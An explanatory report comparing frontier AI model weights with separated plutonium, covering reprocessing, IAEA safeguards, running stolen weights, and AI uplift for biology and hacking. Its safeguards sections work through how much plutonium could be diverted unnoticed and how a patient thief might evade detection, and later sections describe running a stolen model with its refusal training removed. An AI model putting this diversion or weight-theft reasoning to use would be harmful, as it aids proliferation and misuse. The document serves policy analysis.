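# Frontier model weights and separated plutonium compared as stocks of dangerous material

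## What are separated plutonium and model weights?

Separated plutonium is plutonium that a chemical plant has removed from spent reactor fuel. States make nuclear weapons from plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and obtaining such material is the hardest step in making a weapon. Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training, stored as a file. They determine what the model does, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without asking its developer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Both separated plutonium and the weights of such a model are small and portable, but producing them takes an industrial effort that few organisations can afford. Some writers on AI policy therefore ask whether frontier model weights need the kind of control that governments apply to plutonium.

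### How plutonium forms, and what reprocessing changes

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors make it as a by-product. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium, most of which is uranium-238, an isotope (a variety of the element) that cannot sustain a chain reaction. The energy comes mainly from the rarer uranium-235, whose nuclei split and release more neutrons when a neutron hits them. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs one of these neutrons becomes unstable, emits two beta particles, and becomes plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction.

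A power reactor that burns uranium produces plutonium for as long as it runs, whether or not anyone intends it to. Plutonium makes up about 1 percent of the fuel by the time operators remove it from a light-water reactor, the most common type, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

That 1 percent is hard to get at because it is mixed with fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments left when nuclei split. Fresh spent fuel gives off so much heat that operators first store it in pools of water, and it stays dangerously radioactive for many decades, according to *nuclear power waste*, an explainer by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers. To obtain 8 kg of plutonium, a thief would have to carry off most of a tonne of this fuel and then extract the plutonium in a shielded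 chemical plant. Specialists therefore call spent fuel "self-protecting". The protection is good enough that a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, made it a benchmark in 1994, saying that surplus weapons plutonium should become "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel. The protection weakens over time because most of the fission products that supply the radiation decay within a few centuries, while the plutonium lasts far longer.

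Reprocessing removes the radiation barrier at once. A reprocessing plant cuts up the spent fuel, dissolves it, and chemically separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the fission products. This makes no new plutonium, but it leaves the existing plutonium in a form that a person can approach and carry away. The National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023) concludes that fuel cycles that separate weapons-usable material carry greater risks of proliferation and terrorism than burying the spent fuel whole, because the material is no longer mixed with highly radioactive fission products.

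Few countries have separated plutonium at scale. Pochon, who had a career at the French Atomic Energy Commission, describes the equipment as complex, heavy and expensive in *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* (2026), and notes that plants need very strong radiation shielding even when the fuel has cooled for several years. Nine countries have separated plutonium for weapons. *Fissile material stocks*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, lists five countries with civilian reprocessing plants: France, Russia, Japan, India and China. Pochon finds that only France, among these five, systematically reprocesses its spent fuel.

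Japan's plant at Rokkasho illustrates the difficulty. Construction began in 1993, and the operator now plans to start it in 2027. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium Separation in Nuclear Power Programs* (2015) estimated that the plant, if it operated, would cost Japanese electricity customers about $100 billion over 40 years. It is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium if the fuel is 1 percent plutonium.

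### How much there is

Such tonnages are easier to interpret with two terms from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons.

The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary defines direct-use material as nuclear material from which someone could manufacture an explosive device "without transmutation or further enrichment", meaning without further time in a reactor or further sorting of isotopes. All plutonium qualifies, whether it comes from a civilian power station or a weapons programme, unless it is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, a rare isotope. Plutonium still inside spent fuel also qualifies, but the glossary classes it as "irradiated" direct-use material, which contains substantial amounts of fission products. Separated plutonium is "unirradiated" direct-use material, which does not contain substantial amounts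 of fission products and would take less time and effort to turn into weapon components.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear device. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The figure includes material lost in manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the amount that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors use it to determine how large a loss they must be able to detect. For natural uranium, which needs much more processing, the significant quantity is 10 tonnes. The difference is a fair measure of how much of that work has already been done to produce separated plutonium.

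*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, published in June 2026 by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, estimates that the world held about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. At 8 kg each, that is roughly 71,000 significant quantities. This figure indicates the size of the stock and is not a forecast of weapons, since states with advanced designs could make more weapons from the same amount, and much of the plutonium belongs to owners with no plans to make any.

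About 140 tonnes are in weapons or available for them. The other 430 tonnes, or some 54,000 significant quantities, count as not available, a label that reflects states' promises rather than the plutonium's physical condition. It covers plutonium that states produced outside their weapons programmes, plus plutonium from those programmes that they have undertaken, by agreement or by their own declaration, not to use in weapons. About 165 of the 430 tonnes are under international safeguards or monitoring. For the remaining 265 tonnes or so, the outside world has only the owner's assurance. States can withdraw their commitments, and Kristensen and Korda note that a Russian law of October 2025 may have done so for 25 tonnes.

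The holdings are very uneven. The figures below come from Kristensen and Korda. Their total is about 565 tonnes because they treat the small civilian stocks of non-weapon states other than Japan differently. The last column divides each total by 8 kg.

| Owner | Separated plutonium (tonnes) | Of which in or available for weapons | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 193 | 88 | 24,100 |
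| United Kingdom | 120 | 3.2 | 15,000 |
| France | 105 | 6 | 13,100 |
| United States | 87.8 | 38.4 | 11,000 |
| Japan | 44.4 | none | 5,550 |
| India | 12 | 0.7 | 1,500 |
| China | 3 | 2.9 | 375 |
| Israel, Pakistan and North Korea | 1.6 | 1.5 | 195 |

North Korea accounts for about 40 kg of that last row, or five significant quantities, after six nuclear tests. This stock is smaller than the rounding in Russia's figure, but it has concerned diplomats around the world for decades.

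Most of the civilian plutonium is left over from a failed plan. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments expected uranium to run short and planned to build "breeder" reactors that would run on plutonium and produce more of it than they consumed. Uranium stayed cheap and the breeders proved expensive and unreliable, but several reprocessing plants kept running. Stocks grew because countries separated plutonium faster than they found uses for it, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

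### How training produces weights

A current AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns its input, such as a piece of text, into numbers. It multiplies these numbers by others, called weights or parameters, and adds the results, layer after layer, until it produces an output, such as a probability for every word that might come next. Changing only the weights can turn a model that produces gibberish into one that writes working computer code.

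No engineer chooses the weights. The developer starts from random values and lets a training procedure improve them. The procedure runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the predicted next word with the real one, and computes a single number for the error, usually written *L* for "loss". It then works out, for every weight *w*, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction:

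*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and *η* sets the size of the step. A single step barely improves the model, but training repeats the step an enormous number of times over vast amounts of text, and the model's abilities build up in the weights. Developers then usually train the model further, with human feedback or on particular tasks, which typically takes much less computing than the main run.

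*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms, and computing power, or "compute". Compute puts frontier training beyond most organisations, because training takes thousands of specialised chips working together in a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that training a frontier system often cost tens of millions of dollars. They also found that the compute used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months, so that figure is best treated as a minimum.

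Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has them can use the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs, called inference, takes much less compute than training. In a network with a trillion weights, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per word-piece, so producing a word-piece takes around 2 trillion operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size uses roughly as much compute as producing 50 trillion word-pieces, or around a hundred billion pages of text. Many large models use only part of their weights for each word-piece, which reduces the compute needed for inference further. Sastry and colleagues observe that inference still takes up most of the world's AI compute, because so many people use the models at the same time, but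 a single holder with a single purpose would not have to meet that demand.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive from any electronics shop. Developers may store each weight with more or less precision, so the same model might take up two terabytes or half of one. A trillion is only a round number used for illustration, since the companies behind the leading closed models mostly keep the models' sizes secret. A model several times larger would still fit on a pocket-sized drive.

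### What the comparison turns on

Eight kilograms of separated plutonium and a terabyte of model weights are both products of expensive work that their holder does not have to repeat. Someone who has the plutonium needs no reactor or reprocessing plant, and someone who has the weights needs no training cluster, training data or research team. Sastry and colleagues, who liken AI training to uranium enrichment, note that public access to a model's weights would let a person with moderate machine learning expertise bypass the compute needed for training.

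The comparison is awkward because weights are information, and in the nuclear case information has not been the bottleneck. Knowledge of how weapons work has spread much further than weapons have, since a state or group with the knowledge but no material usually cannot build one. Weights can be copied as easily as a weapon drawing, but they play the same role as the plutonium. Whether controls designed for plutonium can work for weights depends on six properties.

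Readiness for use depends on how much work, equipment and skill a holder still needs to do harm. Plutonium is ready in the IAEA's sense, but it is not yet a weapon. Weights can be run as they are on suitable hardware, but what a holder can do with them depends on the model's capabilities and on how much its answers add to what the holder could do without it.

The two differ more sharply in scarcity. Only one party can hold a given 8 kg of plutonium, and making another 8 kg requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Economists would call a trained model non-rivalrous, because a second copy costs almost nothing and takes nothing from the owner of the first. Weights therefore stay scarce only as long as every holder keeps them from spreading.

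Plutonium can also be measured in kilograms. Material accountancy, the practice of recording and checking how much material enters, leaves and remains in a defined area, depends on this. Two significant quantities are twice as worrying as one. Weights have no obvious corresponding unit. A hundred copies in one company's data centre may matter less than a single copy elsewhere, and a weak model is no more dangerous because its weights take up a terabyte. The closest measure is the compute used in training, which Sastry and colleagues describe as only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

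Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Model weights do not decay as long as someone keeps a good copy, but a model stays at the frontier only until better ones appear, and the defences around it may improve in the meantime.

How easy a stock is to guard depends on what its owner needs to do with it. A state can leave plutonium in a guarded vault for decades, and the metal's radiation helps detectors find it if someone tries to take it out. A company that makes its money from a model has to keep the weights loaded on machines that answer customers' requests all day.

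That need to serve customers leads to the last property, separability, which is whether people can get the peaceful benefits of the stock without holding it. Most countries with nuclear power stations get their electricity without ever separating plutonium, so governments can discourage reprocessing and still promote nuclear energy. AI companies offer something similar through hosted access, where people use a model over a network while its weights stay on the provider's machines. These users cannot inspect the weights, alter them freely, or keep using the model if the provider withdraws it, and much of the dispute over whether anyone should publish weights is about how much those freedoms are worth.

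## How much more does a holder need before either can do harm?

Neither separated plutonium nor model weights are fully finished products that a thief could use to do harm almost at once. The case for guarding weights like plutonium would be strongest if both were. The work that remains with plutonium depends mostly on how much the holder has already prepared, while with weights it depends on what kind of harm the holder intends.

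### From plutonium to weapon components

The table gives the IAEA's current estimates of conversion time, the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the finished metal components of a nuclear device.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium oxide, other pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures and scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
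| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

Separation removes the longest delay on the plutonium route. A state needs months to make finished components from spent fuel, but only days or weeks from separated plutonium. The chemical form matters much less. Civilian owners mostly store their plutonium as oxide, which adds at most two weeks compared with metal.

The times are short because the IAEA assumes that the necessary plants already exist, workers have practised on substitute materials, and engineers have built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The estimates also exclude the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the device afterwards. The IAEA bases its inspection criteria on the premise that no one can rule out such preparations in any state. Conversion time is therefore a cautious planning figure, and a thief who had prepared nothing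 would have to do all of that preparation as well.

North Korea gives some sense of the real pace. In 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It already had a reactor and a reprocessing plant. It tested its first device three years later, as Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, notes in the foreword to Jones's *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (2018). Diplomacy may have slowed the programme as much as engineering did, so three years is only a loose guide, but it is much longer than seven to ten days.

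Having plutonium already separated would help a terrorist group even more than a state, because a group could hardly build and run a shielded reprocessing plant unnoticed. The group would still need specialists who can handle a toxic, radioactive metal, others who can design a device, and somewhere to work while security services searched for them. No group outside a government has ever built a nuclear weapon.

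### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

The IAEA's direct-use category covers almost all plutonium, whether it comes from power stations or weapons reactors, and some specialists think the category should distinguish between the two kinds.

Weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium differ in their mix of isotopes, because more plutonium-240 builds up beside the plutonium-239 the longer fuel stays in a reactor. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, from Australia's foreign ministry, gives the usual grades as no more than 7 percent plutonium-240 for weapons-grade and 19 percent or more for reactor-grade. Ordinary power reactors typically produce plutonium with about 24 percent. The extra isotopes give off neutrons and heat, which make a weapon harder to design and its explosive force harder to predict. Most civilian plutonium is reactor-grade,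 so the dispute affects how seriously to take most of the civilian stock.

Bruno Pellaud, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department in the 1990s, argued in *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling* (2002) that plutonium from light-water reactors is not easy to use in explosive devices, and is practically unusable in them after a round of recycling as fuel. In 2015, the physicist Alexander DeVolpi set a stricter test, under which material counts as weapon material only if a state can manufacture a weapon from it, test the weapon and produce it for its arsenal. By that test, DeVolpi considers lower-quality plutonium already "effectively demilitarized".

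Most official opinion holds that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons. The US Department of Energy reached this conclusion in findings published in January 1997, which the Canadian campaign group CCNR reproduces on its page *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*. The department said the main drawback was the added complexity of designing, making and handling the weapons. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, quotes Hans Blix, who led the IAEA in 1990, as writing that there was "no debate on the matter" in the agency's safeguards department. Jones argues that weapons made from reactor-grade plutonium can match the size, weight and reliability of those made from weapons-grade. Jones also writes that the United States successfully tested such a weapon in 1962, but that test is disputed, partly because "reactor-grade" then covered anything above 7 percent plutonium-240.

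The behaviour of states gives the sceptics some support. Nuclear powers built special reactors to make weapons-grade plutonium, and according to the Department of Energy, the United States considered spending billions of dollars in the 1980s on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade material. But this only shows what states prefer when they have a choice. The department warned that a state or a smaller group might use reactor-grade plutonium if it could not readily get anything better.

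Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides answering different questions. DeVolpi asks whether a general would want the weapon, while the IAEA asks whether a holder could make something that explodes. The IAEA's question is the relevant one for deciding how well to guard a stock. Outsiders cannot settle it fully because the best evidence is secret and people on both sides have policies to defend. Pellaud was arguing for recycling plutonium, and Jones wants a worldwide ban on it. Still, the governments with access to weapons data have taken the cautious view. Heinonen recalls that the IAEA consulted the nuclear-weapon states about separate categories and decided against them.

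The Australian paper describes the single category as "a policy position" and discusses dividing plutonium into several grades, so that inspectors could concentrate on the most attractive material. Reactor-grade plutonium would still be under safeguards, but with less intensive checks. The question matters in the United States, where the company SHINE wants to build a pilot reprocessing plant. An opinion piece in Scientific American estimates that the plant would separate about a tonne of plutonium a year, or 125 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

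### What it takes to run a model

A holder of weights needs a computer before they are of any use. The main requirement is memory, because a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights sit in memory that the processor can read very quickly. AI companies use accelerators, chips designed for the multiplications in neural networks, with large amounts of fast memory attached. The smallest number of chips that can hold a model is

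chips = (number of weights × bytes per weight) ÷ memory per chip, rounded up.

A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 GB, so a holder using accelerators with 192 GB of memory needs at least six (1,000 ÷ 192 = 5.2). Manufacturers commonly sell such chips in servers of eight, which have 1,536 GB in total. One server can therefore hold a complete copy, leaving 536 GB for the temporary data the model builds up as it processes each request. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the memory needed but usually makes the model's output somewhat worse.

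| Bytes per weight | Size of a trillion-weight model | Chips needed | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 11 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 3 | 1 |

A single server is also fast enough for serious work. If each chip can read 5 terabytes a second from its memory, which is typical of this class, eight chips could read the whole terabyte of weights up to 40 times a second. Each pass yields one word-piece for a given user, so the text would appear faster than anyone could read it. The same pass can serve many requests at once, and models that use only part of their weights for each word-piece run even faster.

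A server with enough accelerators to run a frontier model draws 10 kilowatts or more, about as much as four or five electric ovens, and needs good cooling. In 2025 one cost several hundred thousand dollars, though companies also rent them out by the hour. This is a real barrier for an individual but a small one for a state or a criminal business. Governments can raise it by restricting who may buy the chips. A patient holder could do without accelerators. An ordinary server with somewhat more than a terabyte of standard memory can run the same model, but its memory might deliver only half a terabyte a second. At that speed, a model that used every weight for each word-piece would produce one every two seconds.

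The holder also needs software that performs the model's calculations in the right order. Free programs do this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the design along with the weights. A closed model's design may be secret, in which case a thief who took only the weights would have to work out how they fit together. Installing the system and keeping it running also takes skill with machine learning systems, which many people learn in ordinary jobs and which is much more common than skill in plutonium metallurgy.

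A developer can do more with a model than a thief who has the same model but only one server. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. If one server can run 100 agents at a time, which is a rough guess, 10,000 agents need 100 servers, with 800 chips in total. A thief with one server could do the same work, but it would take 100 times as long, or about a year.

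Hardware limits how much a holder can do with the weights, even when it does not stop the holder from running them. A single server is enough for someone who wants expert advice on one project, but a state that wants to search all of a rival's software for weaknesses, or to speed up its own weapons research, needs a data centre. Plutonium has no close equivalent, because a state with 8 kg cannot get the effect of 800 kg by building a larger factory.

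### Do models help novices in a laboratory?

A running model produces text, code and commands to other programs. Researchers use the word "uplift" for what these outputs add to a person's abilities. They worry about it most in biology, where a model might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test so far. The researchers gave 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came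 from.

The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

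The trial's result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 40 percent of the group with AI (about 31 people) and 19 percent of the group without it (about 14) would succeed. At the low rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

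The partial results suggest some benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

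The trial resembled possessing the weights in some ways. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, were switched off, much as they would be for someone running a private copy. Such a person could also train the model not to refuse and train it further on biology. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and no participant had to combine the tasks into one complete project.

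The result is harder to apply to models of late 2026. The upper limit of 2.6 applies to novices with four hours of training in how to use models that are now well over a year old. More than half of the group without AI managed to keep cells alive, although many people had expected manual skills like this to be the main obstacle. Participants had far more trouble with DNA assembly, for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Better models could correct such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial already make fewer of them. The trial remains good evidence that high scores on written biology tests do not translate directly into laboratory success. But it cannot set an upper limit on what current models add, and it did not test trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

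### Do models help people to hack?

Hacking needs no laboratory, since an attack consists of code and commands, which a model can produce and an agent can carry out. Attackers have to find a weakness in software, called a vulnerability, and then develop a way to take advantage of it, called an exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was much better at both, and gave selected organisations early access so that they could secure their software.

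Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked that announcement against the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single scale and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure exploit development, where Epoch AI considers the advance clear.

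The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage of the model for this purpose, so the organisations may have found more partly because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the new one mainly produces fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

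Test results do not establish that a model can do damage in practice. One test in the scale switches off standard protections that real systems use, and several results come from the developers themselves. Defenders can also use the same models to fix weaknesses before anyone attacks. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose scores were also above the trend, without a wave of disasters. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI could monitor how people used the model, which nobody can do with a stolen copy.

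In a case from June 2026, weaker models helped someone do harm. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS obtained the hacker's working files and found that many of the instructions were vague and unskilled, and that the models filled in much of the technical work. The hacker also carelessly edited a CV on the same machine, which revealed their full name and location.

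In the hacking case, the harm really happened and the records show that the model did much of the work, which is evidence the biology trial lacks. But it is a single case with no control group, and people with modest skills broke into companies long before AI could help them. The hacker also used hosted models and never held any weights. Uren argues that the same person could now do as much with an open-weight model on a local machine, although such models still can't carry out fully automatic attacks.

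Evidence about AI models' hacking abilities goes out of date quickly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a step up over earlier models, especially on simulated attacks with many stages. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newest models exceeded that pace too. Even at 4.7 months, abilities would more than triple between April and December.

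Epoch AI's finding on exploits is a minimum for what the best models of late 2026 can do, since newer models should do at least as well. The biology trial found little effect, but that result may no longer hold once models improve.

### Who would use such help?

A holder of either stock must also want to do harm, and the record on terrorism so far is thin. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, says that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. However, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that AI developers and government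 institutes now consider a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack a credible concern.

These positions are compatible, since a group's past habits don't reliably predict what it would do with a tool it has never had. They suggest that those most able to steal frontier weights are not those who would gain most from them. A capable intelligence service may be able to steal a closely guarded model, but it already employs expert hackers and biologists, so it would mainly gain speed and scale. An unskilled group would gain more from expert help but is less likely to be able to steal the model. If someone publishes the weights, that group no longer needs to steal them.

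### Is there really no fabrication step?

Weights can be compared with plutonium by applying the IAEA's assumption that the holder has already prepared everything else. For a stolen model, this means that a server is running, the software works and the operators have practised on an open-weight model. Copying a terabyte over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, and loading it into memory takes little longer. The equivalent of the conversion time is therefore well under an hour, compared with at least a week for plutonium metal. Without that preparation, the holder of a model might need days or weeks to rent or buy the hardware and get the software working, while a holder of plutonium would probably need years.

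Weights need almost no fabrication before they can be used for hacking. The model's output is already the tool, though the holder still has to choose a target and get past its defences. That can be difficult against a well-protected organisation, but it takes no factory or rare material.

Someone who holds model weights and wants a biological weapon still has to make it, because the model supplies only instructions. Hong and colleagues gave their novices a working laboratory and the materials, yet about 95 percent of those with AI had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks. The IAEA's assumptions are generous in the same way. Such a holder is in some respects further from a weapon than a prepared state with separated plutonium. Better models may shorten the work, and trained biologists would have much less of it left to do.

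Mistakes also set back a holder of plutonium more than a holder of model weights. Spoiling plutonium during manufacture leaves less of it to use, whereas someone whose model gives a bad answer can ask again for the price of the electricity. In hacking, where a failed attempt often has little consequence for the attacker, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries may be good enough.

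## How would anyone know that some had been taken?

Even a fully prepared thief needs time to turn plutonium into weapon components, so the owner has some chance to notice the loss and act. Inspectors look for missing plutonium mainly by comparing measured stocks with records. This method is less reliable at large reprocessing plants, where the normal measurement error exceeds a significant quantity, and it cannot detect the theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

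### How material accountancy works

Material accountancy starts by dividing a site into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each area and, when necessary, all the material inside it. One area might be a storage vault, and another the part of a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel.

The operator keeps a running total for each area by adding whatever arrives and subtracting whatever leaves, including waste. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means measuring or estimating every batch of material actually there. The state reports the results to the IAEA, whose inspectors repeat some of the measurements themselves. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between the books and the physical inventory:

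MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 500 kg, receives 120 kg, ships 90 kg and holds 522 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 120 − 90 − 522 = 8 kg. A negative MUF means the operator found more material than the records showed.

In a store of sealed cans, inspectors can count the cans and check their identity numbers. The IAEA expects a MUF of exactly zero in such a place, and any other figure points to a bookkeeping mistake or a missing can. Counting would miss a can that someone had emptied and put back, so inspectors also measure a random sample. The number of cans they need to measure is

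*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

where *N* is the number of cans, *D* is the number a thief would have to empty, and *β* is the chance of missing the theft that inspectors are willing to accept. In a store of 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief would have to empty four cans to get one significant quantity. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors would have to measure 528 cans. Seals save much of this work, because inspectors who find a seal intact can rely on an earlier measurement.

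A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in bulk, as liquids and powders that flow through pipes and tanks. The operator cannot count a liquid, so it measures the volume and concentration, and both measurements have errors. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment or ends up in waste, where it is hard to measure. The IAEA therefore expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) at a bulk plant to differ from zero even when nobody has taken anything. Its standard for the uncertainty of a plutonium balance is 1 percent at a reprocessing plant and 25 percent at a waste store.

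### How much could a large plant lose unnoticed?

A 1 percent error at Rokkasho, which would separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Because this is a standard error, the annual MUF would fall within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three if nobody took anything.

Inspectors therefore need a threshold below which they treat a shortfall as measurement error. If they accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors:

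detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. The same calculation gives the chance of an alarm for smaller losses.

| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Stealing one significant quantity of plutonium hardly changes the odds of an alarm. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar figure for Rokkasho, 246 kg.

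Inspectors could lower the threshold, but then they would have more false alarms to investigate. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) report in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the IAEA's outside advisers recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent with fewer than 5 percent false alarms. They also warn that operators who face too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. Lyman had argued earlier that people accept false alarms at airports and should accept more of them for plutonium. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would raise the detectable loss to about 318 kg.

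Taking stock more often would also help, because less plutonium would pass through the plant between balances. In a week the plant would separate about 154 kg, and 1 percent of that is 1.5 kg. Multiplying by 3.29 gives about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, since workers have to clean out the equipment first. Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy, estimating how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant keeps running. These estimates can be rough; Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6 percent for one such system at Rokkasho.

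Weekly balances also offer less protection against a patient thief, who could collect 8 kg in a year by taking about 154 grams a week. Random errors partly cancel when inspectors add up many weeks, but an instrument that always reads 1 percent too high adds the same error every week, which again totals 80 kg over a year.

### What happened at Tokai and THORP

Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, began operating in 1977. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel sent there should have contained. This was about 25 significant quantities, and nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A few months later Japan cut the figure to 59 kg, which is still more than seven significant quantities. It explained that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal casing of the fuel, and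 29 kg had decayed into another element, americium. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

A separate factory at Tokai, which made reactor fuel containing plutonium, had a MUF of about 69 kg by 1994. The operator knew that powder was sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium, and used a special instrument to measure it. The measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if all the missing plutonium appeared to be in the gloveboxes. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator resisted.

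The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public in 1994. WISE reported that Japanese officials replied that they knew where the plutonium was and that inspectors had checked it in April. The IAEA stated that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing, and the British government told Parliament it had full confidence in this assessment, according to Hansard (1994). The company then spent $100 million to remove and clean the old gloveboxes and install new ones, and by November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg. The clean-up supports the IAEA's account, since most of the plutonium was found in the equipment. But it took more than two years, and the remaining gap was still as large as a significant quantity.

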